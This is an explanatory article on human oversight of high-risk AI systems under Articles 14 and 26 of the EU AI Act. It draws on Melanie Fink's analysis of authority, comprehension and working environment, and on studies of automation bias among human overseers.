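# Melanie Fink on human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

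## What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers, and how Fink came to the subject

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and places strict requirements, including human oversight, on high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires whoever builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign people to oversee them.

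The Act does not define "effectively", and no court has yet done so, because the duty does not apply before December 2027. Until then, anyone who has to comply must rely on the text and legal commentary. Melanie Fink, Associate Professor of European Law at Leiden University, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), a commentary for practitioners and scholars edited by Malgieri, González Fuster and colleagues. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, a summary of the chapter and of a podcast on the same theme, Fink groups the requirements of effective oversight under three markers: the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system, and their working environment. She comes to the article from the law of public administration, so she is concerned with what oversight does for the person affected by a border guard's or tax office's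 decision, which a product-safety lawyer might not consider.

### Who carries the duties

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass a third-party conformity assessment. This applies to some medical devices.

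According to the definitions shown beside the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, for anything other than private purposes. The Act refers to the individuals who oversee the system only as "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned"; "overseer" is a convenient short form.

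A retail chain that receives four thousand applications for shop jobs might buy software to read the CVs and rank the applicants. Recruitment is an Annex III use, so the software is a high-risk AI system. The software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The recruiter the chain assigns to check the rankings is the overseer.

Even in a case this plain, people can be unsure who holds which role. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act into a list of questions for hiring systems built on language models. One question is who is responsible for human oversight, and the paper lists the developer, the recruiter or some other designated role as possible answers. The Act settles part of this by requiring the developer to supply the means of oversight and the deployer to name the person who carries it out. One organisation can also hold both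 roles. A border agency that commissions a risk-assessment tool and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, and owes both sets of duties.

### What Article 14 asks of the provider

Paragraph 1 is a rule about design. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build high-risk AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that natural persons can effectively oversee them during use. The provider must therefore make oversight possible, but someone else has to carry it out. Because the overseers must be natural persons, a second AI system that monitors the first may help them but cannot replace them.

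Comparing Article 14 with Article 22 of the EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes clearer how much the word "effectively" adds. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies the ways people take part in automated processes, reads that wording as requiring a person to be part of the decision process. A clerk who approves every output without reading it is, in a thin sense, part of the process. On this reading, Article 14 demands more: systematic preparation, a real capacity to intervene, and a contribution to reducing risk. The paper concludes that somebody who only supervises a running system may protect people better than somebody who perfunctorily signs each decision. As an argument from the wording of the two provisions, this is persuasive.

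The same word may also extend the provider's duty as the technology changes. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) considers systems that carry out tasks on their own initiative. It argues that if an overseer who can only react is not effective enough with such systems, Article 14 already obliges providers to design them so that people can oversee actions before they happen. The argument depends on that condition, and the Act does not settle whether it holds.

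Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from using the system as intended and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that could be expected from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, if the provider of the CV software intends it to help recruiters decide which applications to read first, and a hurried manager rejects everyone below the top fifty without reading their applications, the provider should have foreseen that misuse.

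The paragraph adds that oversight matters in particular where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management, data quality, documentation and cybersecurity. If the software marks down women because of its training data, the provider has to deal with that first under Article 10, on data, and the recruiter is meant to catch any bias that remains. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* follows the same order, starting with the risks identified under Article 9, on risk management, and then considering which oversight measures would address them.

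Paragraph 3 makes the measures proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Software that proposes a shortlist to a recruiter needs less than software that sends out the rejections itself. The measures may take either of two forms, or both:

- The provider builds the measure into the system before sale, where that is technically feasible. For the CV software this could be a screen that displays which parts of an application drove its rank, with a control for restoring an applicant whom the software has screened out.
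- The provider identifies a measure before sale that is suitable for the deployer to carry out, such as having a recruiter read a weekly sample of the lowest-ranked applications.

Either way, the provider has to work out what the measure is. A sentence in the manual telling customers to ensure appropriate human oversight would hardly be enough.

Article 14 also lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, including staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, it also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift that requirement if they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a great deal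 of harm.

### What Article 26 asks of the deployer

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the provider's instructions for use. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system operates. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on the market.

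Deployers also have several smaller duties. Those that control the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must inform those people. The retail chain's applicants therefore learn that software ranked them, but Article 26 does not entitle them to speak to the recruiter who checked the ranking.

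It is disputed whether deployers must carry out the oversight measures that the provider has identified. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that providers must specify the measures but that the Act "does not mandate implementation" by deployers. This reading seems too strong. Article 26 does not expressly order deployers to implement the measures, but paragraph 1 requires them to follow the instructions for use, so they are bound by any measures that the provider writes into those instructions. Paragraph 3 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which reads as a freedom to choose how, not whether, to implement them. The gap that the paper describes would still arise if a provider left its measures vague or kept them out of the instructions.

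### Telling the two failures apart

Suppose the CV software displays only a score, and the recruiter can neither see how it was reached nor restore a rejected applicant. The provider has failed to meet Article 14. It has also breached Article 16(a), which, as reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires providers to ensure that their systems comply with the requirements for high-risk AI. The chain cannot fix this by appointing a better recruiter. The fault is present in every copy sold, from the day of sale, even before it harms any applicant.

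If the software does everything it should, but the chain assigns oversight to a trainee with orders never to depart from the ranking, the system complies and the provider has done its part. The chain is in breach of Article 26, but only for as long as this arrangement lasts, because its overseer has no authority.

Often the fault will not lie clearly with either the provider or the deployer. For example, a recruiter might miss a warning that the software displays in small grey type on the third screen. The chain would blame the interface, and the software company would blame the recruiter's training. Articles 14 and 26 contain no formula for dividing the responsibility, so a regulator would have to examine both the design and the workplace.

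### When the duties begin

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of an Annex I product law. According to the recitals, the reasons were delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

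The Omnibus left the wording of both articles alone. Its list of amendments passes from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which flags amended passages, has no flag on Article 14. Several changes elsewhere do affect their reach:

- For Annex I products, the Commission can limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, and so of Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It must adopt the acts specifying these cases by 2 August 2027.
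- Machinery leaves the Act's direct regime. The Commission is to write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery regulation instead.
- Systems already on the market before the new dates stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. Where public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- The general duty to ensure that staff understand AI has become a duty to support the development of that understanding, with no guaranteed level for any individual.

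The change for public authorities matters most for Fink's subject, since an asylum office could keep using an older system for years before Article 14 applies to it. Article 26 still requires the particular people who oversee a high-risk AI system to be competent and trained, which limits the effect of the softer rule on staff knowledge. The Omnibus also adds Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission is to issue guidelines.

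### Fink's route to oversight

Fink first worked on the legal accountability of Frontex, the EU's border agency, and on what people can do when the EU itself violates their rights. Leiden University's profile *Melanie Fink* lists a 2018 book on Frontex with Oxford University Press and a grant from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, from 2021 to 2025, to study whether EU remedies give victims of rights violations effective redress. She now researches automated public administration, border management, and how EU constitutional law bears on digital regulation. A Veni grant from the Dutch Research Council funds her work from 2025 to 2028 on explanation rights and human involvement when public authorities use AI.

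Fink's op-ed *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Access to Justice* (2021) appeared on 10 May, less than three weeks after the Commission presented its proposal for the Act on 21 April. Her article on explanation requirements and automated administration followed in the *European Law Review* in 2022. Its theme, the duty of public authorities to give reasons for their decisions, became the core of the Veni project. In a talk in Liège, reported in Leiden University's *Gateways for Humanity* (2023), she said that such duties presuppose a human decision-maker and that an algorithm may leave no human in that role. *The Hidden Reach of the EU AI Act*, on Verfassungsblog (2025), extended the argument to national authorities, on the ground that the AI Act makes the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights apply, and with it EU standards of procedural justice.

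Fink linked oversight to reason-giving in a proposal that Leiden University (2025) recorded that May, suggesting that overseers could serve as "human explainers", a bridge between a complex system and the people its outputs affect. The 2026 chapter then covered Article 14 as a whole. In the accompanying podcast, Fink pointed out that "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a person involved in an automated decision process, does not specify that person's role. It can mean an engineer at the training stage, a civil servant who reviews individual outputs, or someone who can stop the system, and each role has different demands.

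## What makes oversight effective: authority, comprehension and environment

Article 14 lists abilities that the overseer of a high-risk AI system must have, but it gives no test for when those abilities are enough for effective oversight. A European technical standard is meant to supply more detail, but it was still a working draft in January 2026, according to the working paper *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

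Fink gives the undefined word "effective" some meaning with three markers: authority, comprehension and environment. In the podcast that Leiden University summarises, she says that when some of these are missing, civil servants may be formally accountable for a decision made with AI but lack the understanding or the time to influence it. She calls this setting the human up for failure.

Articles 14 and 26 do not use Fink's three headings, so sorting the provisions under those headings takes some judgement. The table shows one way to do this, and Fink's own arrangement may differ.

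| Marker | What the provider must make possible (Article 14) | What the deployer must supply (Article 26(2)) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Disregarding, overriding or reversing an output (4)(d); intervening in the system or stopping it (4)(e) | Authority |
| Comprehension | Understanding capacities and limitations and detecting anomalies (4)(a); interpreting output correctly (4)(c) | Competence and training |
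| Environment | Suitable interface tools (1); measures that fit the context of use (3) | Support |

Article 14(4)(b), on awareness of automation bias, belongs partly under comprehension and partly under environment.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, sorts the same list differently. Its non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025) places points (a) and (c) under understanding and points (b), (d) and (e) under autonomy. These groups roughly match Fink's comprehension and authority. The guide also discusses interfaces and staffing, but as measures to take, so Fink's scheme differs mainly in treating the overseer's working conditions as a separate marker of effectiveness.

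An example from Fink's 2025 post on Verfassungsblog can show how the markers work. A public authority uses AI to profile students by their risk of committing student loan fraud. It relies on the profiles to decide whose homes to inspect and, possibly, who must repay. Fink uses the case to work out which steps of a national procedure fall under EU law. She notes that the authority must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before using it and assign a person to oversee it during use.

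The post does not describe that person's working day, so these details are invented for illustration. The system scores every student from 0 to 100 and lists those above 80 for inspection. A caseworker reviews the list before the inspectors set out. One student on it rents a room from her aunt, two streets from her parents' house. The system treated the short distance as a sign that she lives with her parents, but the authority's files contain her tenancy agreement and proof that she pays rent.

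### Authority

Article 14(4)(d), as worded on the European Commission's page, requires that the overseer be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The caseworker could judge a file without looking at the score, or look at it and give it no weight. He could also take a name off the list, or call off an inspection the authority has already ordered.

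Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the operation of the system as a whole or bring it to a halt "in a safe state". Halting the student system is simple, because the authority can choose its inspections another way until the fault is found. Halting the smart insulin pump that AESIA uses as an example is harder, because a pump that just stopped delivering insulin could harm the patient. Its safe state might be a fixed background dose.

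A stop button gives the overseer the technical ability to stop the system, but permission to use it has to come from the employer. If the caseworker needs the director's signature to stop the system, it keeps running until the director signs, and the director may never have looked at a profile. An employer can also grant permission formally but discourage its use, for instance where a manager reprimands everyone who delays the inspections. The provider cannot fix either problem, which is why Article 26(2) separately requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary authority. Under Recital 73, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, the system should respond to its human operator, and the overseer should have the authority to carry out the role.

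Article 14(4) requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a person need not approve every output before it takes effect. *AI Agents Under EU Law* takes this to mean that the provider's risk assessment determines whether people review actions beforehand, during or afterwards. It argues that reviewing an action afterwards is not enough if the action is irreversible and the remaining risk would be unacceptable. On that reasoning, the caseworker needs to be able to remove a name before the inspection, since nobody can undo a search of a student's home. A later review may be enough for a repayment demand, since the authority can withdraw it and refund the money, although a student who has to pay in the meantime could still suffer.

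Suppose the caseworker understands the system, has half an hour for each file and works with a clear screen. He reads the tenancy agreement and concludes that the score is wrong. But an internal rule requires an inspection for everyone who scores above 80, and he may only attach a comment. The inspectors visit the student despite his comment.

If the student complains, the file will show that the caseworker reviewed her case. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that Fink's 2025 preprint on Article 14 warns that overseers can become a "liability sponge", absorbing responsibility for failures they could not realistically prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book on the law and security of AI data, makes a similar point using the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone". The book argues that an overseer's approval does not transfer legal accountability,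 which stays with the organisation under the GDPR. It offers this as a proposition because no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's actions.

### Comprehension

Under Article 14(4)(a), overseers must be able to understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" and to monitor it, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. Point (c) adds that they must be able to interpret its output correctly. Neither provision requires them to explain how the model computes a result. A nurse can use a thermometer well without knowing how the sensor works, as long as she knows the normal range and that a hot drink distorts an oral reading. If it shows 45 degrees, she should suspect that the thermometer is faulty.

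Technical knowledge is not enough either. The engineer who built the student system may not know that students often rent from relatives, and so would see nothing odd in a high score for the aunt's tenant. AESIA therefore wants overseers to be properly trained in the process the system supports, since they have to evaluate the output and make the final decision.

AESIA's guide goes further than the Act in one respect. It says overseers should understand a system's capabilities and limitations "in detail", and that people should be able to interpret its reasoning mechanisms. Article 14 requires a proper understanding of the relevant ones, and point (c) refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available". If nobody can follow a model's computations, its provider might never meet AESIA's standard, but could plausibly meet the Act's with good evidence of how often the system errs, for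 which people and in what conditions.

AESIA's example, a system for granting public aid, shows what such evidence could look like. The officials who grant the aid receive plain-language information on whether the system follows the aid policy, how accurate its predictions of social exclusion have been, and whether similar families get similar predictions. They can also see the details of individual predictions. The technicians receive the same information in technical form. Most of this information covers the system's record across many cases, which an official could not work out from one family's file.

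In the student case, suppose now that the caseworker is free to remove names and again has half an hour for each file. The student's score is 85, and he takes this to mean that she is 85 per cent likely to be committing fraud. In fact it means that she scored higher than 85 per cent of borrowers. Of 10,000 borrowers, the 2,000 who score above 80 go on the list. If 200 of the 10,000 commit fraud and the list catches 160 of them, only 8 per cent of the students on the list are committing fraud. A caseworker who believes the 85 per cent figure will suspect that the student's tenancy agreement is a sham, whereas he would probably accept it as ordinary proof of where she lives if he knew about the 8 per cent.

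That is a failure to interpret the output, under point (c). A failure under point (a) could be harder to notice. For example, a municipality might change the format of its address records, so that the system reads the new entries as missing and the next list contains three times the usual number of students from that town. Each file looks plausible by itself, so the caseworker will suspect a fault only if he knows roughly what a normal list looks like and how heavily the system depends on addresses.

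Article 26(2) requires both competence and training, but the Act defines neither. A sensible reading is that competence is the ability to do the job and training is preparation for it, including for the particular system. An experienced loan officer might know what proves residence but never have learned what the system's score measures, while a new recruit might have completed the software course but not know what proves residence. AESIA recommends testing people after their training to see whether they have absorbed it, which is more informative than a certificate of attendance.

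### Environment

The Act does least to regulate the overseer's working conditions. Article 14 mentions neither time nor workload. It does require appropriate interface tools and measures suited to the context of use, and Article 26(2) requires "the necessary support" without defining it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists the overseer's circumstances, the overseer's personal qualities and the system's design as factors that help or hinder oversight.

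Workload is the easiest of these conditions to measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a reviewer who handles three hundred proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. The book treats the resulting approvals as evidence that the oversight design has failed. It would fix the problem where the system drew a faulty inference about a person, rather than rely on the reviewer to catch the result. The AI Act sets no maximum caseload, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. But a deployer that gives its overseers too little time to read the files can hardly claim to have given them the necessary support.

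Hiring more reviewers is one remedy. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes another, which is to review some decisions more closely than others. A credit score close to the decision threshold, for example, would receive closer review than one far from it. When a reviewer holds up one of an AI agent's actions, only the steps that depend on it would wait, so that delays don't tempt the organisation to cut back on review. This would save time, but it would miss some kinds of error. If the system has misread an address, it may give an honest student a score of 95, and a caseworker who concentrates on scores between 78 and 82 will overlook her case.

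The interface affects how much an overseer can do in the time available. AESIA observes that interfaces for monitoring AI systems are usually still at an "embryonic" stage, although people with no technical background have to use them. The caseworker can check a score faster if the tenancy agreement appears next to it rather than in a separate archive.

Overseers also need their institution's support. A caseworker who suspects that one town's addresses are wrong needs somebody who can check the data and a manager who will accept the delay. AESIA suggests a structure that brings together managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. *From human in the loop to institutional oversight* (2026), a study of courts, argues that judges may lack full control over the AI systems they use, and that dedicated bodies should take on oversight so that responsibility does not rest with judges alone. Such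 a body could form part of the support that Article 26(2) requires, but it could not take over the role entirely, because the deployer must still assign oversight to natural persons.

In the last version of the student case, the caseworker may remove any name and knows that only 8 per cent of the students on the list are fraudsters. But he now receives 240 files a day, which leaves him two minutes for each, and opening a tenancy agreement in the archive takes five. He checks a handful and approves the rest for inspection, including the student who lives with her aunt. The authority's records would show that a trained official with full powers approved her inspection.

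This is why paperwork can be poor evidence of effective oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that compliance teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it satisfies Article 26(2). A chart can show who has formal authority, but not whether the caseworker understands the score or has time to open the archive. A regulator would need test results and caseload figures to assess that.

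The share of outputs that overseers reject would help too, but a rate close to zero could mean either that the system is very accurate or that the overseers are powerless. Someone would have to re-examine a sample of cases to find out which. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for effective oversight, acknowledges that criteria for compliance are hard to put into practice. It also warns that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control.

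### Two people for a biometric match

A remote biometric identification system searches a database for the person whose face or other feature it has captured, whereas a phone only checks whether its owner is unlocking it. A larger database is more likely to include someone who merely looks similar. That risk helps explain why Article 14(5) requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify a match separately.

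Under the rule, a biometric match has no consequences until two people confirm it, so either of them can block it by declining. Overseers usually have to intervene to stop an outcome, as in the student case, where the inspection goes ahead unless the caseworker steps in.

The word "separately" matters for the check's accuracy. Suppose a system returns 1,000 matches, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer mistakenly confirms one wrong match in ten. A single reviewer would let through five. Adding a second reviewer with the same error rate, but whose mistakes were independent of the first's, would reduce that to one wrong match in every two such batches. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match, or if both make the same mistake because they are looking at the same blurred photograph. Recital 73 allows the two to work for the same organisation,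 and one of them may be the person operating the system, so their independence depends largely on how the deployer arranges the work.

The requirement for two separate checks when using biometric identification systems has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. *AI Agents Under EU Law* overlooks this exception and describes the requirement as absolute. The exemption has to come from EU or national law, so a police force cannot exempt itself because it is short of staff. Even when the two checks are not required, the rest of Article 14 still applies, as does the deployer's duty to assign a competent overseer with authority and support.

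The exception is still large, because police forces and border agencies are among the most obvious users of such systems. If a legislature used it in the example of the 1,000 matches, five wrong matches would get past the reviewer instead of an average of 0.5, assuming the reviewer has time to look properly at each photograph.

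## Automation bias and the limits of a duty to make overseers aware of it

An overseer who has authority, enough time and a good understanding of the system can still agree with it too readily. Psychologists studied this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation and other fields long before today's AI systems. Article 14(4)(b) brings it into EU law. It is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute and Hannah Ruschemeier of the University of Hagen write in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that they know of no earlier EU provision that names one.

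### What the provision requires

In the European Commission's consolidated text, point (b) requires providers to supply a system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The word "remain" suggests that this awareness should last as long as the overseer uses the system, so a warning that a recruiter read once during induction would hardly be enough. "Automatically relying" and "over-relying" are also different faults. A recruiter who accepts a ranking without checking it relies on it automatically, even if the ranking is right, while one who reads every CV but gives the score more weight than its track record justifies is over-relying.

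The duty applies "in particular" to systems that supply information or recommendations for decisions that people make, such as the CV software and the student loan system.

Point (b) does not require anyone to prevent, reduce or measure the bias. Read alone, it would let a provider put a reminder on every screen and do nothing more, even if overseers kept approving every output. In a more ambitious opinion, quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, the European Parliament referred to experiments on over-reliance and called for safety by design and training-based oversight "in order to overcome such automation bias". The final recitals contain no such passage.

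Laux and Ruschemeier nevertheless read the duty strictly. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight, so in their view providers must take measures that make automation bias less likely, and enforcers must check whether those measures worked. This is the better reading, because a reminder that changes nobody's behaviour does not help the person whose application the software has misjudged. But Article 14(4) requires only proportionate measures, so a provider could still argue that a reminder was enough for its product.

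### Fink's proposal: make authorities explain what else they considered

In her 2021 op-ed, written when the provision was still part of the Commission's proposal, Fink worried that officials might neglect other information once an algorithm had suggested an outcome. An authority's reasons for its decision might then amount to no more than "because the machine said so".

Fink called the explicit recognition of automation bias "valuable in itself", but thought that combating it might take more. She suggested requiring authorities to tell the person affected how they had considered other available information or alternative outcomes. In the student loan case, a repayment demand would then have to explain how the authority had considered the tenancy agreement, which a caseworker could not truthfully do without opening the archive.

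This idea is attractive because nobody has to establish what the caseworker was aware of. But a caseworker can easily add a stock sentence about having considered all the documents, or accept the score first and look for reasons afterwards. The idea would work only if courts insisted on specifics.

The op-ed also identified a legal reason to defer to AI systems. In actions for damages, the Court of Justice has held that reasonable reliance on another authority's assessment may exclude liability. In those cases the other authority was the Commission, but Fink noted that the same reasoning might extend to AI systems. If it did, an authority might be safer in court after following a wrong output than after departing from a right one, even if its overseers understood automation bias well.

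In her op-ed, Fink proposed an extra safeguard around the human check without questioning whether people could perform that check well. Five years later she was more doubtful. In the podcast that Leiden University summarises, she observes that people are not great at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs. She ends her 2026 chapter with the limits of human oversight and warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer.

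### Who can prevent the bias, and how to prove it

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act places the explicit duty on the provider, although automation bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. The causes they cite from the psychological literature include tiredness, conscientiousness, accountability for outcomes, training, workload, the difficulty of the task and the design of the interface. The provider controls the interface and the instructions for use, but not how many files a caseworker receives each day.

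Laux and Ruschemeier would narrow this gap by interpretation. They find it plausible that the deployer's duties under Article 26(2) extend to awareness of automation bias, to the extent that the deployer controls its causes. That seems right, since it would be odd for the legislature to single out one bias and then excuse the organisation best placed to deal with it.

Enforcement is harder because awareness is a state of mind. A breach of Article 14 can lead to a substantial fine, but a single wrong approval proves little about awareness, since the recruiter may have misread a CV or had a defensible reason to agree with the software. Psychologists usually establish a bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and recreating a workplace as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what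 the overseers had learned about the bias and how long they spent on each decision. Time stamps showing forty approvals in ten minutes would be strong evidence.

Even then, an expert may not know which decision was correct. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of hiring software treats a result as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software selects three women and four men for interview, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the threshold. An overseer who lets the list stand may have deferred to the software, or may have concluded that a difference of one person in such a small group did not indicate unfairness. The provider's threshold does not bind the overseer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law instead.

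Two further gaps lie outside Article 14:

- A system in an Annex III area can escape the high-risk rules if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may over-rely even on an output meant only as support. The provider makes this assessment itself, and no authority reviews it beforehand.
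- Awareness does not settle whether a person really took the decision. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated under Article 22 GDPR if it rests decisively on a score, even where a person has the power to decide otherwise. An organisation could thus satisfy Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) and still have made an automated decision.

As a remedy, Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the current state of research on human-AI interaction, including research on biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. One easy way to do this would be a checklist of causes and remedies approved by psychologists, although Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, caution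 that checklists may be ineffective.

Fink, Laux and Ruschemeier agree that naming automation bias is not enough. Fink's remedy rests on what an authority owes the person affected. A court can check this in a single case, but it would not help someone rejected by a private employer. Laux and Ruschemeier focus on design and working conditions, which matter for both employers and authorities, though a fault there may become visible only over many decisions. The proposals fit together well because, if authorities had to record what else they considered, expert witnesses could examine those records as well as time stamps.

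### What the experiments found

Laux and Ruschemeier cite experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) on public-sector decisions. Each participant received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and evidence that contradicted it. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but their test compared the two sources, so it would not reveal whether people deferred too much to both.

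A second experiment repeated the test and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for this tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. A caseworker with this habit might question a high fraud score for one student and accept the same score for another because of her surname. Reminding the caseworker not to trust the machine too much would not address the problem, because trust in machines is not its cause.

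Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it helps to judge a case before seeing an AI's assessment. They recruited 150 people in Spain online and gave each three criminal cases with seven witness statements. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group judged first and then saw the rating. Participants could answer high, medium or low.

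In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2 per cent of those who judged before seeing its rating gave the right answer, against 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen it. But once the first group saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2 per cent gave the right answer, against 34.2 per cent of the other group at the same step. That difference was not statistically significant.

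Only 25 of the 150 people endorsed the machine's wrong rating, while 58 gave the right answer, so the other 67 must have settled on "medium". The error led these 67 away from the evidence, but they did not fully accept the machine's rating. An agency that tracked only how often its overseers changed an output would count 125 changes in 150 cases and might be satisfied, although fewer than half of those changes were correct.

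In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine clearer cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, against 28.2 among those who had seen the AI's rating. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. Again the benefit disappeared after the wrong ratings appeared. Only 31.3 per cent of the judge-first group and 29.5 per cent of the other group were right in all three cases where the AI erred.

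*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a more recent randomised trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions were free of errors for one group, but the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes into those shown to the other. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the doctors exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

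This result makes it harder to dismiss automation bias as a problem of untrained volunteers. Because every participant had taken the course, however, the study does not show that the training was useless. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice raising one group's scores.

### From volunteers to trained officials

Agudo and colleagues used members of the public partly because earlier work on algorithms in justice had found that laypeople and professionals behave alike. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, offers support from medicine, at least on the effect of seeing the AI's output first. It reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw a language model's explanation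 first. This complicates Article 14's reliance on interpretation tools to help overseers understand outputs.

Figures from real offices look worse than laboratory figures but are harder to interpret. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time. Yet only about two in ten of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2 per cent covers all ratings and the two in ten only the high ones, so officials could be agreeing mostly with sound low ratings rather than accepting the system's errors. Agudo and colleagues also mention that an official who changes a rating needs a second person to validate the change, so the low rate of disagreement may have more to do with this extra work than with automation bias.

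From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories, and advisers had formal authority to override it. In practice they often could not intervene, which Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary of a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, attributes to heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation. Making the advisers aware of automation bias would have left most of these obstacles in place.

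Some evidence from practice is more encouraging. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, describes a study of child-welfare screening in which a risk-assessment tool had produced erroneous scores. Agudo and colleagues list that study among recent work that, like their own, did not find excessive compliance. The laboratory results therefore support the modest claim that a wrong output can distort an official's judgment, but that how often it does so depends on the task and the workplace.

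### Whether warnings, training or a different order of work would help

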